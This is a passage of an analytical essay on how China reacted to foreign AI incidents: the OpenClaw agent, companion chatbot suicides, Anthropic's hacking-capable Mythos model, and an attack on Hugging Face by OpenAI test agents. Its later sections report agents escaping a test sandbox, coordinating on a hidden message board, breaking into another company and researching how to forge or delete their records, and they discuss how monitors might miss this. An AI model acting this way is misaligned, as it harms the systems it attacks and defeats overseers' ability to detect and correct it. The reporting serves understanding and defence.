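Work on agent safety had also begun before the March alerts. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on it in early February. On 10 February, five days after MIIT's first warning, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark that covers agents, as well as deception and loss of control in frontier models. That was too soon for OpenClaw to have prompted the release. China was already drafting a national standard on agent security.

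Concordia AI still expected OpenClaw to speed up this work significantly, and there are some signs that it did. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March, listed agent safety among its priorities on 4 April, and then published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. The opinions call for tighter management of extension tools and early warnings about agent supply chains, and CNCERT had raised the issue of malicious plugins in March. This match is only suggestive, though, because plugins are a weak point of agents in general. OpenClaw most likely made an existing project more urgent and perhaps added a few details. I doubt the opinions would look very different without it.

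### Companion chatbots and the American lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the American company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had killed himself that February after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a romantic partner. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI. They say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, began confiding in it and discussed suicide with it before his death. The complaints give the families' side, and it is harder to determine whether the chatbots caused the deaths than whether they responded badly.

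CAC published draft rules for "anthropomorphic interactive services" on 27 December 2025, four months after the Raine lawsuit. The draft covered products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, images, sound or video. In it, CAC promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision that would prevent "abuse and loss of control (失控)", another example of how loosely Chinese officials use 失控.

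One provision of the draft closely matches the American cases, requiring a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025 that also addresses suicide, so the drafters may have been responding to foreign legislation as much as to the deaths that prompted it.

CAC and four other bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026. Concordia AI compares the two versions in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026):

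| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, in force 15 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All "human-like" AI | Only "continuous emotional interaction"; exceptions for tutoring and productivity tools |
| User at risk of suicide | A human takes over | The provider takes "necessary intervention measures" and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Modes for minors | One | Several, for different age groups |
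| Parental consent | Less specific | Specifically required for users under 14 |
| Virtual relatives and partners for minors | No complete ban | Banned |

The revisions are some evidence against the view that the American deaths were the main cause of the rules. After the consultation, the drafters weakened the suicide provision, which was the part that most closely resembled those cases. They also narrowed the rules' scope, which might now exclude a homework helper of the kind Adam Raine first used, at least until the conversations became a lasting emotional relationship. If the drafters had been thinking mainly of the lawsuits, they would probably have defended these parts.

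The ban on virtual partners for minors fits the Setzer case well, but it also fits a long Chinese tradition of restricting what children can do online. The final text cites among its legal bases the regulations on protecting minors online and the personal information law, which already required parental consent for handling the data of children under 14. The drafters therefore did not need a foreign example for the age limit.

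### Domestic reasons for the companion rules

Chinese authorities had also acted against companion apps in China before the draft. In June 2025 CAC's Shanghai branch summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with virtual characters, over sexual content that could harm minors. In September a Shanghai court convicted two developers of another companion app, Alien Chat, of producing obscene material for profit. Both cases concerned obscenity, so they would not by themselves explain a provision on suicide.

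The companion rules were also part of a larger programme. Within a few weeks in spring 2026, the authorities issued rules on ethics review, standards for humanoid robots and a draft on digital virtual humans. Duan, Wang and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun see in these measures a common concern about AI gaining influence over people's minds and relationships by taking on a personality, a face or a body. Regulators would probably have reached companion chatbots before long even without the incidents abroad.

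The Chinese legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin draw on foreign experience in a 2026 article on targeted regulation of these services, proposing advance risk assessments and more precise definitions. They warn that strong emotional bonds can lead to dependence and cause safety incidents. They also object that the rules use too few criteria to identify vulnerable people, and want mental health included. Age limits don't protect a depressed adult, who may be in more danger from a chatbot than a cheerful fifteen-year-old.

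CAC's own reasons are more general. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) quotes an official on promoting the sound development and regulated use of these services. The evidence for American influence is therefore limited to the timing and the suicide provision. These make some influence plausible, since the lawsuits were well known by late 2025, but the domestic cases and the existing rules on minors explain more of the final text.

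### Why the warnings were fast and the binding rules slow

China issued an official warning about OpenClaw about three months after the program's release, and placed limits on state bodies roughly five weeks after that. The policy document followed in May. But by September it had not led to any binding rule on agents, and the mandatory standard was still being drafted.

The order was reversed for companion chatbots. The draft rules came fourteen months after the Garcia lawsuit and four months after the Raine lawsuit, and the final rules took effect less than eleven months after the Raine lawsuit. This was slower than a CNCERT alert but quick for a binding regulation. The rules also gave companies specific duties, unlike the opinions on agents.

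Part of the difference is that warnings need no public consultation. But the two cases also differed in how the foreign event was connected to the Chinese product. OpenClaw is open-source software, so a vulnerability disclosed abroad was also present in Chinese copies of the same version, and CNCERT could pass on the warning almost unchanged. A death linked to Character.AI shows only how one American product behaved, so before acting on it, a Chinese regulator has to judge whether domestic chatbots would behave the same way, and domestic complaints are better evidence of that than an American lawsuit.

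The binding rules depended more on whether regulators knew what to require. Chinese internet companies already had experience with age limits, parental consent and special modes for minors, and CAC could extend these to chatbots. There was no equally familiar way to check that an agent stays within its permissions. TC260's report put a basic security framework for agents first among its proposed standards, which suggests that this work was still at an early stage.

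The state wanted both OpenClaw and AI companions to succeed. Shenzhen was preparing subsidies for OpenClaw while banks were telling staff to remove it, and the rules on companions encourage their use in childcare and care for the elderly. The State Council's AI+ plan promotes both agents and companion applications. When the state wants a product to succeed, an incident abroad can lead to rules on how people use it, but only a much more serious incident would make Beijing hold the product back.

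Incidents abroad seem to matter more when the product is already used in China, most clearly by speeding up warnings. But their influence is also harder to prove in these cases, because once millions of people can install an agent or talk to a virtual partner, Chinese regulators face domestic complaints, security flaws and worried parents. They might well have acted even if nothing had gone wrong in the United States.

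## How did China react to Claude Mythos?

Nobody in China could officially use Claude Mythos, whereas OpenClaw ran on computers all over the country. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and it gave Mythos only to a small group of American organisations. Chinese observers were therefore reacting to a published description of the model, not to an accident or to software they had to patch.

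### What Anthropic disclosed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said some of this ability had emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions, highlights that the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a media library, and that it had escaped a restricted sandbox and leaked information to the open internet.

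Anthropic did not release the model to the general public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected partners use a limited version for defensive work, to find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but no Chinese company. Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits for them and planned to charge $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out.

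Britain's AI Security Institute soon independently confirmed Mythos' ability with a simulated 32-step corporate cyberattack that no earlier model had completed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to show which model is better. GPT-5.5's result also weakened the case for Glasswing, since the partners' head start over other developers had lasted about three weeks.

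On 7 May OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, the second model that China's state security minister would later name. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes it as a more permissive version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) presents the limited preview as help for people who defend networks. From Beijing's perspective, Anthropic and OpenAI were both giving a powerful hacking tool to organisations they trusted, but not to China.

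### Respect and suspicion in the technology press

ChinaTalk found that the Chinese technology press regarded the announcement of Claude Mythos with "slightly-grudging esteem", and that few writers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. They responded this way even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls on China and often warns about AI in the hands of dictatorships. Some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI".

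GeekPark, an outlet for entrepreneurs, published a defence of the decision to withhold the model. Its pseudonymous author argued that only public disclosure of the threat could get defenders to act, but that making the capability itself widely available could set off a chain of disasters. The author called the release a high-stakes bet on Anthropic's doctrine of responsible AI, but said nobody yet knew whether the judgement was correct. The same article recalled that Anthropic had accidentally leaked more than 500,000 lines of its own code in late March, which suggests that it might also fail to keep a dangerous model secret.

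Founder Park, a sister publication, was more suspicious. It satirized Amodei as telling the world that evil nations were six months to a year away from the same ability, and that Mythos would protect any upright company that shared Anthropic's values and paid. It also argued that weaker laboratories had been able to learn from the best models because anyone could buy access to them. They did this partly by distillation, which means training one's own model on a stronger model's outputs. If the leading laboratories stop selling their best models, weaker ones can no longer learn this way, and may not even find out how the leading models work. Founder Park therefore concluded that it was an illusion to believe Chinese companies would soon catch up.

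Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, took a position between the two. It saw the limited release as both a sign of genuine concern about safety and a claim to pricing power ahead of a possible stock market listing, since companies that wanted the strongest model would have to join Glasswing and pay its prices.

This sympathy predated April. In January an influential WeChat account, AI Era, published a faithful and earnest summary of an essay by Amodei on the dangers of advanced AI, and called him "gentle and elegant". In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) takes this as one sign that such warnings are surprisingly well received in Chinese technology media. GeekPark's respect for Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that Mythos changed anyone's mind, because some Chinese readers were already willing to believe a warning from an American laboratory.

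By June some writers had tired of the drama around Mythos. Anthropic had by then released Fable 5 for ordinary users and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 routes risky requests in fields such as cybersecurity to an older one. *AI的神话与理性的回归* (Bai, Li and Liu, 2026), an opinion piece in the business magazine Caixin, started from the meanings of the two names and argued for a return to reason instead of mythologising AI.

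### Cheaper attacks and slower repairs

Security specialists had more practical worries. A researcher identified by the pseudonym Wen'an told X.PIN, a Chinese consumer technology outlet, that if Anthropic's technical account was true, half the people in internet security should "jump into a river". Wen'an then said that this was hyperbole and that the published flaws would not let anyone empty an Alipay account or spread private WeChat messages across the internet.

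Wen'an worried that models like Mythos would let more people carry out serious attacks. Such attacks had required real skill and often months of work, but now they might require only a person who can describe what they want. Wen'an did not think this made Anthropic irresponsible. Wen'an thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first, because AI can follow the logic of a business and notice an insider misusing a valid key, which older security tools miss.

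China-based analysts at IDC, a market research and consulting firm, objected to the selection of Glasswing partners. They said Chinese security companies would fall further behind foreign competitors because they could not use Mythos to improve their products. They also said Chinese companies stayed exposed to software flaws for longer, because they had to find the flaws themselves, while Glasswing partners could learn of them and repair them quickly. Chinese finance, energy, government and health systems run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws.

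IDC overstated the second disadvantage. When the maintainers of an open-source program fix a flaw, they normally publish the fix, and anyone can install it, including a bank in China. The FFmpeg patch, for example, also helps Chinese users. But outsiders are worse off during two periods. Before the fix is published, the partners know about the flaw and outsiders do not. After it is published, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then look for systems that have not installed it.

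The second period can be long. Yang Xiaoning, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, said in September that attackers and defenders now compete on a timescale of hours, while the industry takes about 43 days on average to repair a high-risk flaw, according to *从被动防御向主动协同、智能防御转变* (Cui and Wang, 2026), a report in Science and Technology Daily. Joining Glasswing would not have solved slow repair, which is a domestic problem. IDC's argument was stronger for software made and used mainly in China. Glasswing partners have little reason to search that software for flaws, but a foreign intelligence agency with access to a similar model would have reason to do so.

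### Official unease

Chinese officials had a further reason to worry in June, when the Trump administration barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. 观察者网's *美国禁止境外获取Mythos，AI“意识觉醒”危机来了？* (2026), a commentary from a nationalist news site, reported the ban under a headline about a crisis of AI "awakening". Claude had never been officially available in China, so the ban changed little there in practice, but it made the exclusion American policy as well as a company's choice.

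In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing were increasingly anxious about Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary use. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* repeats the report and adds that officials were drafting possible countermeasures, including sanctions and adding American AI companies to a restricted-entity list, in case Washington acted first against Chinese AI firms. Anthropic has no business in China, so penalizing it would have been mostly a signal before the September summit.

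The sources for all of this are unnamed, and officials who expect to negotiate have reasons to publicise their grievances. The two complaints also suggest different fears. Officials who feared Mythos mainly because AI of this kind is dangerous would not obviously want more organisations to have it, whereas officials who feared being the only ones without it would want access, or a Chinese version if access was refused.

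### What Chen Yixin wrote

On 13 September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI in *全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), an article in CAC's magazine. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls the article one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses the dangers.

Chen mentions Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber under the second risk, a "disruptive upgrade" of cyber attack and defence. He writes that AI also helps people write malware faster, and that "some countries and organisations" can now automatically chain vulnerabilities into an attack and complete complex hacking tasks. He attributes the danger to states and groups that use the models. He does not describe a model acting against its makers' wishes, although Mythos had escaped from a sandbox in April and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face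 in July.

The other five risks follow the same pattern:

- Political security comes first. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
- Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive data to foreign products. Chen includes OpenClaw here.
- Countries with a lead in AI use export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
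- AI unsettles the way society is governed. Chen mentions opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible.
- AI changes warfare. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped to identify targets and support decisions.

The list does not include loss of control. Only the fifth risk is largely about faults in AI systems themselves, and these are familiar problems with automated decisions.

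Chen warned about what the models make possible and did not claim that anyone had used either one against China, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Martin also observes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, but attacks had not risen in proportion. Chen did not mention Chinese hacking either. A few days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for unknown flaws and found several in a major security product. Anthropic said two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Wen'an had predicted something close to this in April, except that in this case the attackers were in China and an American company raised the alarm.

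Chen's remedies match his description of the threat. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026), he wants firm Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety, better early warning, regular guidance for companies and government departments, and more research on chips, development frameworks and other core technology. The platform could eventually be used to check whether Chinese models have dangerous hacking skills, but none of the listed measures requires such checks. More domestic chips would not make models safer, though they would make China less dependent on the countries Chen worries about.

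Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who concludes that Beijing sees AI safety "through a lens of rivalry". That description clearly fits Chen's article, which opens by calling AI the main arena of technological competition and a new arena of rivalry among major powers (translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). But a minister for counter-espionage would probably write about spies and foreign weapons whatever his colleagues think of runaway AI, so his article alone cannot show how the rest of the government understood Mythos.

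A speech the next day by Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of CAC, is more informative because CAC is China's main AI regulator. Wang told a forum at the national cybersecurity week that traditional defences could not cope with organised, state-level AI attacks. He called for an AI-driven national cyber defence system, security agents, and faster improvement in the 网络安全能力 (cybersecurity capabilities) of Chinese models. The phrase could mean how secure the models are, but it more likely means how good they are at cybersecurity work, because the passage is about using AI for defence. Wang also asked for better laws and standards, but his answer to an attacker with a model like Mythos was stronger Chinese models.

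### The search for a Chinese Mythos

Chinese security companies had reached this conclusion months earlier. On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security firm 360, called Mythos the AI era's "cyber nuclear weapon" in a speech at ISC.AI, China's leading cybersecurity conference. He said China needed its own system for attack and defence, and that 360 had one to offer. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026) describes the speech as a sales pitch. It was one, but Zhou could still be right about the threat.

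Zhou's comparison supports the case for his product. A country that faces a nuclear weapon wants either a treaty or a weapon of its own, and Zhou argued for the weapon. But nuclear weapons spread slowly, because the materials are scarce and enrichment plants are hard to hide. An OpenAI model came close to Mythos on the British test within a month of the announcement. If this ability comes with general progress in AI, as Anthropic believes, many developers will have it within a few years. A stand-off between two nuclear powers would then be a poor guide.

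No independent body appears to have checked 360's claim to have an equivalent tool. A useful test would be a simulated attack like the British institute's, on a network controlled by people outside the company. A list of flaws found by 360 would be weaker evidence, because scanning programs also find flaws, and linking several into a working attack is harder than finding one. Until somebody runs such a test, 360's tool is better evidence of Chinese demand for these tools than of China's technical ability.

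Zhou's message had shifted somewhat by September. At a forum in Tianjin, he again called for automated attack and defence, under the slogan 以模治模 (using models to govern models). According to Yicai's *周鸿祎呼吁网安行业尽快形成AI漏洞发现、自动化防御和智能体安全体系* (2026), he also called for controls over an AI agent's whole life cycle, so that people can audit it, intervene and block it. This request treats AI itself as a source of danger, but it came after the July attack by OpenAI's agents, so Mythos may have had little to do with it.

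Developers of general models were also trying to catch up. In June Tang Jie, a cofounder of the Beijing company Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expects one in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk. If either date is roughly right, the Chinese government will soon have to decide who may use such a model.

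On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the Reuters report also said that future powerful models might be kept from public release altogether. ChinaTalk's staff imagined three outcomes: an open release as before, a Chinese Glasswing that begins with ministries and state-owned companies, and a secret model that only the state can use. One staff member gave the Chinese Glasswing a 65 percent chance, while another thought the secret model most likely, at 45 percent. These numbers are informed guesses, and their wide spread suggests that outsiders know little about what regulators intend.

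Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and the technology writer Kevin Xu also expect something like Glasswing, but started by the state instead of an AI lab. If they are right, Anthropic will have given Beijing an example of how to release a dangerous system, which could influence it alongside any warning it took from Mythos. A government that gives its power companies two months to fix their systems before anyone else gets a model has accepted that the model is dangerous, even if it also enjoys the advantage of early access.

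### A capability to match or a warning about AI?

None of the Chinese reactions to Mythos that ChinaTalk translated in April discusses the sandbox escape. They discuss software flaws, prices and access. ChinaTalk chose the passages, so others may have paid the escape more attention, but Chen also left it out five months later. The omission suggests that these writers did not take the disclosure as a warning about AI itself, since anyone who did would find a model getting out of its makers' control at least as important as the software flaws.

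A second test is whether the state became more careful with Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 after the Mythos announcement, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July. A ChinaTalk writer saw no sign that officials closely scrutinized either release, and noted that the government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. Regulators and developers talk informally, so officials may have checked the models privately. Still, if officials had concluded in April that a model with strong hacking skills is dangerous whoever builds it, the way China releases such models would probably have changed visibly by the summer.

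The evidence on the other side comes mostly from people with less power. GeekPark's writer and Wen'an both accepted that some models should not be released to everyone at once. The scientists who met in London in April, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, warned about AI-driven attacks by small groups, which are a danger whichever country the model comes from. The strongest evidence from within the government is that in July officials were still considering whether to bar some Chinese models from public release, which makes sense only if they see a danger in the models themselves.

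China's official reaction was a reasonable response to how Anthropic and Washington handled Mythos. Anthropic announced it as a model with exceptional hacking skills and gave American organisations a defensive advantage, and Washington then closed access to foreigners. Any government left out would have asked how to protect itself and how to get the same ability. The American government also treated the model partly as a national asset.

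Developing a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would not remove the risk of cyberattacks on China. Z.ai and Moonshot publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify, and ChinaTalk describes the cybersecurity of Chinese state-owned companies as notoriously poor. If a Chinese equivalent were released this way, criminals could use it to attack Chinese power companies and banks. Anthropic has so far kept Mythos out of criminals' hands.

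## How did China react when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos were mostly about who had access to it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised a different problem, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. CAICT did not have this kind of evidence when it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

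### What happened in July

To test how well its models could attack software, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, and turned off some of the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. Some of the tasks were extremely hard, perhaps impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way out of the test environment and onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

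On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. The system had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

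The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. The attack had previously seemed to be the work of one or two agents, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

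### A Chinese model to the rescue

The first wave of Chinese coverage focused on Hugging Face's disclosure that the commercial services for leading AI models had blocked its requests to analyse its logs, so it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), on its own computers. The services blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone planning one.

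On 23 July the state-run tabloid Global Times published a long report in English, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the paper that the incident had exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. He found it ironic that American "national security guardrails" shut out the people defending a network. The report mentions a "rogue agent built with OpenAI technology" but does not explain that the agent had escaped from a test. Someone who read only this article would have learned more about the limits of American safeguards than about OpenAI losing control of its models.

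Much of the rest of the article is about American restrictions on Chinese AI. Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and almost 200 American companies were urging the government not to cut off access to them. Global Times also said that Chinese models had made up 41 percent of Hugging Face's downloads in the past year. It was useful in this dispute to have an example of an American company turning to a Chinese model in an emergency.

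Xinhua wrote that Z.ai's model had "saved the day" (救场). On Weibo, state-led channels promoted the hashtags "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". ChinaTalk cautions that Beijing may not have ordered this, since Chinese media know that patriotic stories attract readers. In Hong Kong, *OpenAI模型「越狱」入侵Hugging Face 终靠中国智谱GLM-5.2紧急救场* (2026), an article in Sing Tao Headline, reported internet users' jokes that American AI had hacked an American company and only a Chinese model could save it.

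Western media and commentators helped create the rescue story, so Chinese outlets could quote foreigners for most of what they wanted to say. Global Times credited Reuters with the report that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to rein in a rogue agent. AsiaOne, in Singapore, ran the Reuters story as *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited the case to argue that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argued that a ban on Chinese models would have prevented an American company from defending itself in this way.

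The danger itself also got attention in July, mainly in Chinese-language outlets. On 28 July, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, published a short video for the general public, *OpenAI智能体侵入Hugging Face，AI真的会“造反”吗？* (2026). The video was about whether AI might one day develop a will of its own and rebel, and what people should watch out for in everyday use. Hugging Face's review of the attack offers little support for the idea that the agent was rebelling. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the review, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

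The technology press followed the case through the summer, so Chinese readers of technology news knew well before the August reports that more than one stray agent was involved. On 6 August, IT之家's *OpenAI 披露攻击 Hugging Face 前，AI 智能体秘密建立内部留言板* (2026) reported on a talk by OpenAI researchers at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. The researchers said that agents had been leaving each other messages on a board inside OpenAI's systems for about two months before the attack. OpenAI had deleted the board, but two days later the agents found another way to communicate.

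### What did GLM-5.2 actually do?

Hugging Face described a smaller role for GLM-5.2 than the headlines suggested. It named the model only in connection with the analysis of the attacker's logs, which held more than 17,000 events. The analysis reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said that this took hours instead of the usual days. The company first noticed the attack through its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals from everyday noise, but it did not say that GLM-5.2 was one of those models.

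Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) distinguishes detecting the attack from analysing it later. But Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company had used the Chinese model both to detect the attack and to understand it. A commentary in HK01, *AI模型自主發動攻擊* (2026), even credited GLM-5.2 with finally stopping the attack.

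It is less clear whether GLM-5.2 helped to contain the attack. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had contained it "very quickly using this model". OpenAI said that Hugging Face had already begun containment and forensic work with its own open-source models when the two companies' teams first spoke. But the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports closely, saw no evidence that open models had provided significant real-time defence. ChinaTalk, which cites both Jernite and Patel, concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack afterwards.

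Patel's caution about the headlines is reasonable, but the August reports are not the best place to look for such evidence, because METR and Redwood were studying how OpenAI's agents behaved, not how Hugging Face defended itself. Analysis can also help contain an attack, because a company that knows which credentials an intruder has used knows which ones to cancel. GLM-5.2 may well have made the clean-up faster, but no published account shows that it detected the agents or stopped them during the attack.

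Anquan Neican, a Chinese cybersecurity think tank, concluded from the incident that Chinese models are better than American ones at cyber defence. The incident would not have shown this even if the Chinese model had played a larger role, because Hugging Face had compared a model on its own computers with models it could reach only through filtered commercial services. Fortune later reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's. An equally capable American open-weight model could probably have done the same work. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, an advantage that does not depend on where the model was made.

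A model that does not refuse to examine attack code is also useful to attackers. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought an unrestricted open-weight model might have been behind the intrusion. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, telling Forlini that defenders needed the same capabilities as attackers and that open source was the fastest way to supply them. Like Z.ai, he had an interest in this conclusion, because his company's business depends on open models. HK01, by contrast, asked whether very capable Chinese open models could fall into the hands of people with bad intentions.

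Part of the problem was also fairly easy to fix, and after the attack OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, who can use its models for more security work than ordinary customers can. This would not help a company that has not been vetted when an attack begins, so it still makes sense to follow Hugging Face's advice to choose a capable model that can run on the company's own computers and have it ready beforehand.

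### Agents that nobody had told to attack

The reports of 26 August gave Chinese journalists much more to write about than the choice of a model for reading logs. OpenAI and the independent investigators also published Chinese translations. On 27 August, *突发：OpenAI首次公开入侵Hugging Face完整报告* (2026), by the technology account 新智元 (AI Era), described 1,200 agents that had formed a group and called themselves a "swarm".

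On 29 August Science and Technology Daily published a long report by its journalist Zhang Jiaxin, *AI智能体入侵“抱抱脸”事件调查报告提示，人工智能发展应敲响安防警钟* (2026). Zhang relied on the two investigations and on American newspapers and magazines, and did not mention GLM-5.2. According to the report, one agent set up the message board and handed out tasks, and the others sent back flaws and methods they had found. More than 50 agents discovered the board within hours. They also researched extensively how to falsify or delete records of their actions.

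Zhang was specific about OpenAI's failures but did not use them to attack the United States. OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages around 26 May, but the managers responsible for monitoring and incident response still did not know about the channel on 6 July. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, twelve days after agents first got past its safeguards. It acknowledged that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning might have revealed the activity a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also promised a round-the-clock response team that would alert the right people within 30 minutes of a serious incident.

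Zhang's lesson applies to any developer. Safeguards had mostly been designed for a single model, where a company can limit the model's permissions and cut its internet connection. In July the agents created their own channel, shared what they learned and divided up the work. No human had told them to attack Hugging Face. Zhang wrote that AI safety researchers could no longer avoid asking how to detect such behaviour and stop agents from increasing the danger by working together. People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper, republished the article the same day under a shorter headline that called for sounding the alarm on security in AI development.

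ChinaTalk finds it remarkable that a state newspaper gave so much space to an incident that had little to do with China. It also suggests that such threats may not yet be a top concern for decision-makers, because the article proposes no policy. That is weak evidence, since the article was a news report about a foreign investigation that was three days old. CAC's Wang Lihong warned about sandbox escapes on 1 September, three days after the article.

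The two waves of coverage came from different outlets and responded to different news, so the shift from laughing at OpenAI to taking the problem seriously may not show that China changed its mind. Global Times was writing in English for foreigners during a dispute over Chinese models. Science and Technology Daily was writing in Chinese for readers interested in technology, and had already covered the danger in July. The most surprising details in July were that an AI lab had accidentally attacked another company and that the victim had used a Chinese model. In August there were well over 100 new pages about how the agents had behaved. The August coverage was not all neutral, however. A commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV published a long attack on Anthropic on 30 August.

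### What the specialists concluded

Chinese security specialists were more interested in how to contain agents than in which country's models were better. Huang Wenhong of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under MIIT, told Science and Technology Daily that agents can probe a system around the clock, link several flaws together automatically and make tens of thousands of cheap attempts. He said "AI must be used to fight AI", with software that spots strange behaviour at machine speed, monitors everything an agent does and isolates it automatically (translated by ChinaTalk).

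This resembles the calls for stronger Chinese AI after Mythos. But Huang added that companies should restrict every agent's privileges and treat it as a potential insider threat, a term security staff normally use for an employee who might misuse legitimate access. His advice implies that a company may need protection from its own AI, even when no outsider has tampered with it, and it would apply to a Chinese developer as much as to OpenAI. Chen Yixin's September article, by contrast, was about people and states that use AI as a weapon.

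Huang's full monitoring would also be difficult to carry out, because it would need records that the agents cannot access. The July agents studied how to forge their records, and METR found that at least a fifth of them showed interest in tampering with transcripts. A monitoring system that relies on an agent's own account of its actions could therefore miss the behaviour it is meant to catch.

TechWeb's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI模型自主攻击Hugging Face事件真正可怕的地方* (2026) reports that by 23 July Zhou Hongyi of 360 was explaining what he found truly frightening about the attack. A few days later he called it a key watershed for AI safety, according to 新浪网's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026). He was most concerned about the persistence of AI agents. A human hacker who fails hundreds of times may get tired or decide that the target is not worth the effort, but an agent can fail ten thousand times, read the error messages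 and try again. Zhou therefore thinks AI has changed the effort behind an attack as well as the skill.

He wanted developers to set hard limits in advance on how long an agent can run, how much computing power it can use, what permissions it has and which networks it can reach, and to cut it off immediately if it behaves abnormally. A time limit makes sense against an attacker that can keep going without rest. But companies want agents that can work for many hours, and a developer that stops its tests early will learn less about what its models can do.

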